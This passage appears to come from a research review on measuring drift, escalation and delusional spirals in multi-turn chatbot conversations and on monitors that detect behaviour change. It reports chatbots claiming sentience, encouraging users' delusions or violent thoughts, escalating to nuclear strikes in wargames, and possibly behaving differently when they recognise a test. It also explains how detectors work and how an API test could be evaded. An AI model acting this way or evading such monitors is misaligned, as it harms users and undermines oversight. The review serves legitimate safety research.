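A missing variable can also reverse the result of a stability test. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) studies agents that correct a numerical estimate using an error that may be several steps old. At each step, an agent subtracts α times that error from its estimate. If the error is current, the estimate converges for any α between 0 and 2, and at α = 0.5 the error halves at each step. If the error is five steps old, α must stay below about 0.285. At 0.5, the agent keeps correcting for an error it has already removed, overshoots, and swings back further each time. A researcher who recorded only the present error and assumed no delay would wrongly conclude that the system is stable at α = 0.5.

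In that paper's experiment with language models, a program calculated each corrected estimate and gave it to the agents with instructions to follow it and use no outside knowledge. The results show that agents can pass on such a correction, with deviations that vary between models, but they do not show that agents naturally follow the equation.

Severity and accuracy leave out even more. A war novel and a message from someone planning revenge can have the same severity score but are likely to continue differently. Carson acknowledges that a model can refer back to earlier text, so the current severity only approximately determines the next.

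Reitich tested how much accuracy a reduced state loses over several steps. Mistral first answered with the help of a solution by Llama 3.2, and Qwen 2.5 then checked the answer and sometimes replaced it. Reitich estimated the rates for each step and combined them to predict the final accuracy on new problems. With a single set of rates for all problems, the prediction was 12 percentage points too high for pairs of linear equations. With separate rates for each type of problem, it was less than 2 points too high. Knowing only whether the intermediate answer was right was therefore not enough to predict the final accuracy, but adding the type of problem removed most of the error.

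Such errors appear only when researchers make a prediction before they see the outcome. Yang and colleagues did this when they forecast five rounds from one, and Reitich did it with new samples. Farid's method can use a single run of greedy decoding to calculate the chance of escape at any temperature, and sampled runs can then check that prediction. Dongre and colleagues, however, supported their line with the same conversations they had fitted it to. A stricter test would fit the line to the early turns of much longer conversations and use it to predict the later ones. The line would also have to predict better than always guessing the average, which would do just as well if the divergence behaved like the die.

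## How are drift and escalation scored over many turns?

Fitting an equation to a conversation requires a score for every turn. To get these scores, researchers have a model exchange messages with a partner for a set number of turns, then rate each answer and plot the scores against the turn number. The partner can be a script, another language model or a real person who later shares the chat logs. A script sends every model the same messages but does not react to the answers, while a language model playing the user does. Real chat logs show what people actually write, but researchers cannot rerun them with one message changed.

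Most tests of language models use single questions. Each question starts from an empty context, so even 10,000 of them test only the first turn of a conversation. A chatbot that refuses a request 99 per cent of the time on the first turn may refuse it at a quite different rate on turn 30, when the context also contains 29 of its own answers. Testers can paste a ready-made conversation in front of the question, but this removes the feedback loop, because the model did not write the earlier answers and nobody reacted to them.

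### Probing a conversation without disturbing it

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, an instruction at the start of the context, such as "Always reply in French." To measure drift at a given round, they copied the conversation up to that point, replaced the latest user message with a fixed test question and scored the answer. The question appeared only in the copied conversation, so it could not affect the original. Ordinary code scored the answers, using tools such as a language detector that estimates the probability that a text is French.

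Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow its partner's. In a smaller model, Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention that went to the system prompt. This share stayed roughly level within each answer but dropped from one turn to the next. They suggest that this drop causes the drift, although the measurement shows only that the two occur together. The models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but later studies still use similar probes.

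*SPASM* (2026), for example, measures how well a model keeps to a persona, a character it has to play. The model answers questions, such as what motivates it at this stage of its life, before the conversation and again at later points. Drift is the distance between the embeddings of each later answer and the first. Even a model that had not drifted would word its second answer differently, so this distance has to be compared with the distance between two answers from before the conversation.

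*SPASM* summarises each run by the area under the curve of drift against turn number. This area does not capture the curve's shape, so a drift distance of 0.2 at every turn gives the same result as one that rises steadily from 0 to 0.4.

### A drop that comes at the second turn

Users often explain what they want bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, imitated this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn, and a program scored every complete answer the model gave. The tasks included writing code, querying databases, solving school maths problems and summarising documents.

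Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39 per cent lower when the model received the instruction in pieces over several turns than when it received the whole instruction at once. When the model received all the pieces together in a list, it kept 95.1 per cent of its original score, so the loss came from spreading the information over several turns, not from splitting it.

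Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. A model that always solves the same six of ten tasks has an unreliability of zero, while one that solves every task in six runs out of ten has an unreliability of 100 points, although both succeed in 60 per cent of runs. Spreading the instruction over several turns lowered aptitude by 16 per cent and raised unreliability by 112 per cent, so the models could often still do the task but did so much less consistently.

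When the temperature was lowered to zero, GPT-4o's unreliability fell to 2.8 points with complete instructions, but it stayed at around 30 points in conversations.

The models tended to offer a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on that answer in later turns. Repeating the user's information helped only partly, based on average scores across four tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
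|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with all pieces repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final message contains all the pieces in both the second and last rows, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in the last row because the earlier turns remained in its context.

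In a further experiment, the researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. The loss appeared with two pieces, and further splitting made little difference. A curve of these scores would drop at the second turn and then stay roughly level, so this loss is not drift in the sense of gradual movement.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They attribute the loss to a gap between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean, and report that a method aimed at this gap reduces the loss considerably. The two explanations partly overlap, since a model that answers too early has also misjudged what the user wants at that moment. The most recent models Laban and colleagues tested were from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the figure of 39 per cent may not apply to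 the models of late 2026.

### Reading drift from internal activations

Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can measure drift without judging the text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this for three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a ghost, a poet or a consultant, and answer 240 questions in each role with five different prompts. For each role, they averaged the residual-stream vectors at a middle layer over all tokens in the answers that fitted the role. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers as an assistant. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the assistant's average to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis.

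The position of a new answer on this axis is the dot product of the answer's average vector with the axis. For example, if each vector had only two numbers, an axis of (0.6, 0.8) and an average vector of (2, 1) would give a position of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A low value means the model's internal state is more like its state during role-play than its usual state as an assistant.

Lu and colleagues then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another model as the user. The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened in all three models and with each of three simulated users.

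The average curves can mislead because each point covers only the conversations that lasted that long. Suppose half the conversations score 10 at every turn and end at turn 8, while the other half score 4 at every turn and continue to turn 15. The average falls from 7 to 4 after turn 8, although no conversation's score has changed.

An embedding of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the position of the next answer, but only 10 per cent of the variance in the change from the previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the previous position. However, the embedding also contains information about the topic, so it could predict the position because positions are low in therapy conversations and high in coding ones. Successive messages are also similar, so the latest one would predict little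 of the change even if it fully determined the position.

One of the paper's case studies shows that a model can return after drifting. A prompt made Qwen 3 32B play a broker of inside information, which moved it far from the assistant end. It moved back after several ordinary requests for explanations, and then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

The position is only a rough guide to harm. In another experiment, the model first answered a harmless question in some role and then received a harmful one. The correlation between its position in the first answer and its rate of harmful second answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position explained about 15 to 27 per cent of the variance. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

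### Building a ladder of severity

To measure escalation, researchers need an ordered scale of severity. They list the possible actions, rank them, give each rank a number and keep the numbers hidden from the model. Many call the scale a ladder, after the strategist Herman Kahn, who arranged the steps from a diplomatic protest to nuclear war on 44 rungs.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts 27 actions into six ranks. De-escalation scores −2, keeping the status quo 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. The formula is 2ˣ − 4, where x is the rank from 1 to 6. A nation's score for a turn is the sum of its actions' scores, so one nuclear attack counts as much as 15 acts of posturing.

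Eight copies of the same model played eight nations for 14 turns, with ten runs for each combination of five models and three opening scenarios. Average escalation scores rose from start to end in every condition, but most of the increases were not statistically significant. The largest was for GPT-3.5 in the scenario without an initial conflict, from 10.15 to 26.02. This is a rise of 156 per cent, not 256 per cent as Rivera and colleagues report, because the final score is 256 per cent of the starting value. In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score rose by more than half in a single turn.

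A summed score can hide the most serious actions. In the same scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 without a single violent or nuclear action, while Llama-2-Chat averaged only 4.44, although 2.6 per cent of its actions were violent and 0.2 per cent were nuclear. GPT-4 scored higher because it took many more mildly escalatory actions. Researchers therefore need to report how often each rank occurs as well as the total. The weights assigned to the ranks are also a choice, so Rivera and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other sets.

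### Nuclear crises with newer models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a single-author preprint, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. In each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 actions described only in words. Payne scored the actions on a hidden scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for full strategic nuclear war. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

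Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the games it played against itself. The table shows the share of those sides that reached each level at least once.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | Strategic threat (850 or more) | Full strategic war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
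| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Two of the three cases behind the last column were not the model's choice. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced an action with a more severe one, and it raised two of GPT-5.2's actions from 950 and 725 to 1,000. A score meant to describe the model should use the action the model chose. The action the program carried out still matters for the rest of the game, because the opponent reacts to it.

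GPT-5.2 escalated much further when the scenario set a deadline. The median of its highest level per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that of other scenario details.

The opponent moved to a lower level after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions. Payne reads this as evidence that threats provoked counter-escalation, but the other 75 per cent can include opponents who stayed at the same level, which is not escalation. No model chose any of the eight options below zero, which range from a minimal concession to surrender.

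### Conversations that feed a false belief

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 codes, each for one kind of message, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings. They then used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to check every message for every code.

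It found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of the users' messages. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of theirs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do so within the next three messages were 7.4 times as high, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times as high. The probabilities rose by smaller factors. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages.

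These patterns fit a spiral in which each side encourages the other, but such a ratio can also arise without any influence. Suppose that in half of all conversations each chatbot message has an 80 per cent chance of being romantic, and in the other half neither side ever writes a romantic message. Overall, 40 per cent of the chatbot's messages are romantic, but after a romantic message from the user the figure is 80 per cent. The odds are six times as high, although no message has affected another. To test for influence, an experimenter could copy a conversation, replace one message with a milder one and let both versions continue. Moore and colleagues state that their results are correlations and that causal studies are still needed.

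The codes also record whether something occurs but not how severe it is, so they do not form a severity scale. Because every participant reported harm, the percentages do not apply to ordinary users.

The paper gives conflicting figures for one of its most serious findings, how the chatbot responded to 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts. It reports twice that the chatbot encouraged them in about a third of cases, but elsewhere gives 17 per cent. The 17 per cent figure may be a mix-up, since it matches the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

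Simulated users allow more control. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, a simulated user became more and more convinced that Qwen 3 32B was conscious, and mentioned that relatives were worried. The model was cautious at first but later called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Its position on the Assistant Axis fell during the conversation. Moore and colleagues list several test programs from 2025, such as Petri, in which one model plays the user and another judges the answers. They also cite a simulation by Chandra and colleagues (2026) of how a chatbot's flattery might lead a user to delusional beliefs.

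### Telling escalation from a high but constant level

A chatbot can write severe messages throughout a conversation without escalating. The invented scores below show how to tell severity from escalation. Three chatbots each have one eight-turn conversation, with each turn scored from 0 (harmless) to 10 (most severe).

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores by turn | 6, 5, 7, 6, 5, 7, 6, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 |
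| Average | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Slope per turn | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Extra change for each point of the last score | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First turn at 6 or above | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Chatbot A has the worst average score, but the slope of its scores is almost zero, so it is severe without escalating. B and C become more severe at about the same rate.

To separate B from C, a researcher can fit the kind of line that Dongre and colleagues fitted to drift, which predicts the change at each turn from the last score. For B, the change is always 1. B drifts towards severity, but nothing in its scores suggests that one step makes the next more likely. A scripted user whose messages become steadily more extreme could produce the same pattern. For C, each extra point in the last score goes with about half a point more of increase at the next turn, as escalation requires. The slope for A is negative because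 its scores only fluctuate, like the rolls of the die.

A real study would need many conversations. Even then, the escalation might come from the user's messages, and only an experiment that varies those messages could show how much the model contributes.

### Time to the first failure

Some studies record only when a score first crosses a limit. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which tests models that read both text and images, scores each answer for safety from −3 to 3. A conversation fails at the first turn with a score below 2 and runs for at most ten turns.

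A conversation observed for ten turns without a failure might have failed at turn eleven. Statisticians call such a case censored, because the time of failure is unknown but later than the end of the observation. Medical researchers study patient survival with survival analysis, which includes these cases without treating them as permanently safe. Its basic tool is the Kaplan–Meier curve. At each turn with a failure, the researcher multiplies the curve's previous value by 1 − d/n, where n is the number of conversations still under observation and d is the number that fail at that turn.

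Suppose that out of ten conversations, two fail at turn 3, one ends at turn 4 because the user leaves, two fail at turn 6, and five reach turn 10 without a failure. The curve falls to 1 − 2/10 = 0.8 at turn 3. Seven conversations are left at turn 6, so the curve then falls to 0.8 × (1 − 2/7), or about 0.57. The area under the curve up to turn 10 is about 7.7, which is the average number of turns without a failure out of the first 10.

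A survival curve falls even if a model's risk of failing is the same at every turn, so the fall alone does not show that the model gets worse. *One Battle After Another* (2025) tests how well models follow instructions for up to 50 turns. Half the conversations with the best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, had ended by about turn 15. For the other models, half had ended by around turn 10. A constant risk of 4.5 per cent per turn would also end half of all conversations by turn 15. The steep drops that the paper reports at turns 4 to 5 and 11 to 12 are better evidence that the risk changes.

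The risk at a given turn, for conversations that have not yet failed, is the hazard. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents for up to 20 steps and estimates the hazard h of the action that ends an agent's run:

log(h / (1 − h)) = α(t) + effects of the model and the conditions

The term α(t) has its own value for each step, so it shows whether the hazard rises or falls over time. The other terms measure how the hazard differs between models and conditions. If the hazard is 5 per cent and a condition adds 0.69 to the log-odds, the odds double and the hazard rises to about 9.5 per cent.

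The hazard can also mislead when some conversations are riskier than others, just as the error correction rate can when questions differ. If half of the conversations have a 20 per cent risk at every turn and the other half have none, the overall hazard falls from 10 per cent at the first turn to about 2 per cent at the eleventh, even though the risk within each conversation stays the same.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) relates drift to failure by grouping conversations by their total drift. In the quarter with the most drift, half had become inconsistent after 4.2 rounds, compared with about eight rounds in the group with the least. The hazard, or the rate at which still-consistent conversations become inconsistent, was 1.87 to 2.67 times as high in the high-drift group as in the low-drift group, depending on the statistical model. Total drift is known only after a conversation ends, so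 this comparison does not show how well drift in the first two rounds would predict a later failure.

A first crossing also does not show what happens afterwards. In Payne's game between two copies of GPT-5.2, the first nuclear move came at turn 6, but the game continued to its limit of 40 turns. In the game between two copies of Claude, the first nuclear move came at turn 4 and the game was over by turn 7.

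### What can distort the scores

Many of these studies use a language model as the judge. Researchers test a judge by comparing its labels with people's labels, often using a score called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the study by Moore and colleagues, kappa was 0.566 between the judge and the human majority and 0.613 among the people. But kappa was only 0.08 for the label that marks a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities, so results that depend on this label are unreliable.

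Rare behaviour is especially hard to count. The same judge marked 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but two researchers who read them all confirmed only 82. They did not review every unmarked message, so how many the judge missed is unknown. Lu and colleagues' judge of harmful answers agreed with a person on 91.6 per cent of 200 samples. This is good enough to detect that a prompt raises the rate of harmful answers to 65 per cent or more. The rates of 0.5 to 4.5 per cent that they report without such a prompt are less certain, because the judge's errors could outnumber the harmful answers.

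A judge's errors can also change the shape of a curve. Suppose a judge misses 20 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly marks 10 per cent of harmless ones. If the true rate of harm rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the measured rate rises only from 17 to 45 per cent. Constant error rates therefore make drift look smaller than it is. But if the judge makes more errors late in a conversation, for example because it reads only the last few messages and misses a joke from much earlier, the scores can show drift where there is none. Scoring with code, as Li and colleagues do, avoids this problem but works only for instructions that a program can check.

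Simulated users make errors too. Laban and colleagues checked several hundred conversations by hand and found mistakes by the simulated user or the scoring programs in fewer than 5 per cent. They expect real conversations to go worse, since their simulated user always supplied all the necessary information eventually. But a real user might notice and correct the model's wrong assumption, which their simulated user was not designed to do. In open conversations, the simulated user can also drift, so the curve then reflects the behaviour of both models rather than just the one under test.

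The wording of the prompt can produce part of the result. Payne describes Gemini 3 Flash as a "madman" that embraced unpredictability, but the prompt had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Models often produced arguments that they had to act before an opportunity passed, which Payne counts as support for a theory of rising powers. In at least one scenario, the prompt had described the opportunity as one that might not come again. Rivera and colleagues gave some of their nations conflicting goals and tested only a limited number of other prompt wordings.

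Most of the experiments are short. Li and colleagues stopped after 8 rounds, Rivera and colleagues after 14 turns, and Lu and colleagues after 15. As with the rewriting loops, runs this short cannot show whether a trend would continue. The median conversation in Moore and colleagues' logs was also short, at 14 messages, but some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages over several months. Some pasted text from one conversation into the next to preserve the chatbot's personality, so the feedback loop continued across conversations.

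A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation, but they named the nations after colours, which could have shown that the scenario was a test. A model might choose more extreme actions if it treats the crisis as a game, or be more careful than usual if it detects a safety test, and researchers could not identify either effect from the scores alone. Real chat logs largely avoid this problem, but researchers cannot control the conditions in them as they would in an experiment.

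## How is a change in behaviour detected while the model is running?

Researchers usually analyse drift and severity scores after a conversation has ended, but an operator who wants to stop a run in time has to decide at every step whether the scores so far justify an alarm. Statisticians call this sequential detection. The alarm should come soon after a real change and rarely otherwise, because people stop responding to an alarm that is often false.

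### The CUSUM rule

The best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total S:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the score at step t, and k is a value slightly above the normal score. The alarm goes off when the running total S reaches a threshold. Suppose the normal score is 0.10, k is 0.15 and the threshold is 0.5. A normal score would lower the total by 0.05, but the total can't go below 0, so it stays there. If the scores rise to 0.25, each adds 0.10, and the fifth one triggers the alarm. A single outlier of 0.60 adds only 0.45, and nine normal scores bring the total back to 0.

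Without the limit at 0, a thousand normal scores would lower the total to −50, and it would then take 505 raised scores to trigger the alarm. The choice of k determines which changes the rule can detect. A lasting rise to 0.14 never adds to the total, while a lasting rise to 0.16 triggers the alarm after 50 steps.

The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without a change in which the alarm goes off. The detection delay is the number of steps from the change to the alarm. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers the false-alarm rate but doubles the delay to ten scores. *SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM to the estimated risk of each turn in a conversation. It cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that no rule has a shorter delay than CUSUM at the same false-alarm rate. The proof assumes that the scores are independent and that their distributions before and after the change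 are known, but conversations rarely meet either assumption.

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses CUSUM to find attack text hidden at the end of a prompt. The score is the model's uncertainty at each token, scaled so that ordinary text averages 0. The last point where the running total was 0 is the estimated start of the attack. Setting k to −0.5 improved the results for all six models tested, but it makes the total grow by about 0.5 per token even in ordinary text. This setting therefore suits only short texts, because a long enough harmless prompt would set off the alarm.

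### Alarms that stay valid however long one watches

Another approach is to repeat an ordinary significance test whenever a new score arrives. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 100 independent tests have a 99 per cent chance of raising at least one. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran such a test on a rolling window of scores, and it raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of streams in which nothing had changed.

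An e-process limits the chance of any false alarm, however long the operator watches. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose a classifier normally flags 10 per cent of a chatbot's answers. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money, which is multiplied by 2.8 after each flagged answer and by 0.8 after each unflagged one. At the normal rate, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bets are fair. If the rate rises to 40 per cent, the money typically grows by about 32 per cent per answer and reaches 20 units after about 11 answers.

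In 1939 Jean Ville proved that a gambler who starts with 1 unit and makes only fair bets has a chance of at most α of ever reaching 1/α units. An alarm set at 20 units therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever going off falsely. The gambler's money is a test martingale, a quantity that starts at 1, is never negative, and whose expected next value equals its present value as long as nothing has changed. An e-process is a non-negative quantity that never exceeds a test martingale, so the same bound applies.

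For the bound to hold, the size of each bet can depend only on earlier scores, and the scores must have known limits so that no bet can lose more than the gambler has. The assumed normal average must also be correct at every step, whatever came before. If the normal rate were really 12 per cent, the average factor would be 1.04 and the bound would no longer hold. The scores don't have to be independent or follow a bell curve.

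The protection against false alarms can delay detection. With the fixed bets above, 100 normal answers typically reduce the money to less than 0.0001 units, and a rise to 40 per cent then takes about 46 answers to detect instead of 11. Practical versions, including Li's, base the size of each bet on past scores and keep bets small while nothing seems to have changed.

### Did the product change, or the judge?

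Many companies use one language model to judge the answers of another. If the scores fall, the product may have become worse, or the judge's provider may have changed the judge. To distinguish these causes, Li uses a fixed set of 200 answers that people have already rated. After every five new items, the current judge rates one of these old answers again. Changes in the product cannot affect the old answers, so a shift in the gap between the judge's ratings and the human ones suggests that the judge has changed.

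In one test, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through streams of 1,200 items. Average scores moved by less than 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale. The table compares three detectors given the same ratings of the old answers. Page–Hinkley is closely related to CUSUM.

| Detector | False alarms in unchanged streams | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Significance test on a rolling window | 75% | 73% |
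| Page–Hinkley, with a calibrated threshold | 8% | 8% |
| E-process | 3% | 97% |

Page–Hinkley raised an alarm no more often after the change than in unchanged streams, so it effectively missed this change. The e-process was reliable but slow, with a median delay of 498 items, or about 100 ratings of old answers. On a second dataset, made up of summaries, the e-process detected the same change in 83 per cent of runs.

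A stricter judge is harder to identify, because falling scores also trigger the alarm for the product. Li's rule attributes the change to the judge if the judge's alarm comes first or follows the product's alarm within a set number of items. With a limit of 300 items, the rule was correct in 110 of 120 runs on the first set of data. In another test, with only 50 old answers, ratings after every 20 items and a limit of 50 items, it wrongly attributed 48 of 60 changes in the judge to the product. Li's paper is a single-author preprint, and its streams were assembled from stored scores rather than recorded from a live product.

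### Stopping an agent that is likely to fail

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses similar mathematics to stop agents that are heading for a wrong answer. After every step, a separate program called a verifier scores the run so far. The test divides the probability of this sequence of scores among failed runs by its probability among successful ones. If the sequence is three times as common among failed runs, the ratio is 3. For a run that will succeed, this ratio is a test martingale, so raising an alarm when it reaches 1/α would be valid if both probabilities were known exactly.

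In practice, they have to be estimated from earlier runs, and because of the estimation errors the bound no longer holds. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore take a separate group of successful runs, record the highest ratio each run reached, and choose a threshold that few of these ratios exceed. With their settings, they need at least 49 successful runs to keep the false-alarm rate at 10 per cent. The new guarantee also requires future runs to resemble the earlier ones, so a new kind of task can invalidate it.

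The method was tested on six sets of questions. The table shows the results for one of them, HotpotQA, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40 per cent.

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's scores used directly | 60% | 84% |
| Verifier's scores with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Few operators would accept losing 31 per cent of their successful runs. A stricter limit is possible but would catch fewer failures. On a set of mathematics problems, early stopping reduced token use by 16 per cent but lowered accuracy from 57 to 49 per cent.

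A detector can also recognise failures accurately, but too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tests alarms on the text of several models. For the model Apertus, a rule based on the maximum length of an answer separated failed answers from sound ones almost perfectly, but it never gave an early warning. The best alarm, which read the model's internal activations, was early in 11 of 24 cases.

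### Has the model behind an interface changed?

Most users reach a language model through a provider's interface and cannot inspect its weights. The provider may replace the model, compress it to save money or change the hidden instructions. To detect such changes, a user can send the same prompts at regular intervals and compare the answers. Answers to the same prompt can vary even when nothing has changed, so the comparison needs a two-sample test, which estimates whether two groups of answers could come from the same source.

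*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends only the letter "x" and requests a single token. Some interfaces also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The test averages these logarithms over ten requests from each of two periods and measures how far apart the averages are. It then shuffles all 20 results into two random groups many times. If only 1 in 100 shuffles gives a difference as large as the real one, the real difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

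The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models. In the table, the score is the probability that a test gives a higher value for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. The costs are for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the text of answers to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |
| Comparing accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
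| Tracking token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

Tracking probabilities could detect a single step of additional training, because training usually changes all the weights at once, which shifts the probabilities even for an unrelated prompt. It was much worse at detecting low-rank adaptation, a form of training that uses fewer computing resources and makes far smaller changes.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 interfaces for more than four months. Hourly tests with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would have produced over 200 false alarms a day, so they counted a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. No provider confirmed a specific change, although one said it makes changes regularly.

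Only 23 per cent of the working interfaces on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned the probabilities the test uses. The test also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. A provider could evade the test by recognising the letter "x" and answering it with the old model.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes from the output tokens alone. They search for prompts to which two tokens are equally likely answers. At a temperature of 0.1, raising one of two equal scores by 0.1 increases that token's share from 50 to 73 per cent, which a few dozen answers can reveal. If the two scores were 5 points apart, the same change would have no visible effect. They report a thirtyfold saving over existing methods. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes another test for the related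 problem posed by resellers of model access.

A sensitive test also flags changes that make no practical difference. The sequential test in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets the user set a tolerance. It compares behaviour such as toxicity or translation quality, and needs hundreds of prompts to detect a change.

None of these tests can detect drift within a conversation, because each test prompt starts from an empty context.

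### Early-warning signals near a tipping point

The detectors described so far respond after behaviour has changed. Ecologists and climate scientists look for signs that a system is approaching a tipping point, where a small change in conditions would push it into a different state. One sign is critical slowing down, in which the system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances.

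The simplest model is the one-number system from the beginning with random noise added:

x(t+1) = φ · x(t) + noise

In this kind of transition φ rises towards 1, the limit of stability. At φ = 0.5 a disturbance halves in one step, but at 0.9 it takes almost seven. New disturbances then arrive before the old ones have died out, so the fluctuations grow. If the noise has a variance of 1, the variance of x is

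1 / (1 − φ²)

which is 1.33 at φ = 0.5 and 5.26 at φ = 0.9. Successive values also become more alike, and their correlation equals φ. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives both relationships. They are attractive for language models because a researcher could estimate how close a system is to the limit of stability from its fluctuations alone, without knowing its equations.

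But the variance can also rise for other reasons. Doubling the size of the random disturbances quadruples it, which is about the effect of raising φ from 0.5 to 0.9. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), when successive noise values are correlated, a change in the noise can raise both the variance and the correlation, even in a linear system with no tipping point. The signal also depends on what is measured. In one model in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026), the system's position shows the slowing but its velocity does not.

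Some transitions come without slowing. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) describes how a large random fluctuation can push a system out of a state that remains stable throughout. Slowing can also fail to give a useful warning in the field, as the title of one study indicates: *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings of honey bee colony collapse* (2026).

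The evidence from language is limited. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (Litchiowong, 2026) studied 652 discussions between human Wikipedia editors. In those that turned hostile, several measures of word choice and emotional tone had higher variance beforehand, but the effects were small, at 0.20 to 0.36 standard deviations. Emotional tone was calculated from each whole conversation, including later messages, so that measure could not have served as a live alarm. Results on a second set of discussions were mixed.

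*Human Values Matter* (2026) measures the correlation between successive rounds in a simulated society of language-model agents, which was 0.958 under one condition and 0.985 under another. In the simple model, a disturbance would halve in about 16 rounds at the first value and about 46 at the second. The paper uses the difference to compare how resilient the societies are, but does not test whether a rising correlation would have predicted a collapse. So neither study validates these signals as an alarm for a running model.

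Conversations with a chatbot are also short for estimating φ. With 20 turns and a true φ of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.2, so an estimate of 0.1 or 0.9 would not be surprising. If a single unlikely token or a user's message starts the harmful behaviour, there may be no gradual change beforehand to measure.

### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

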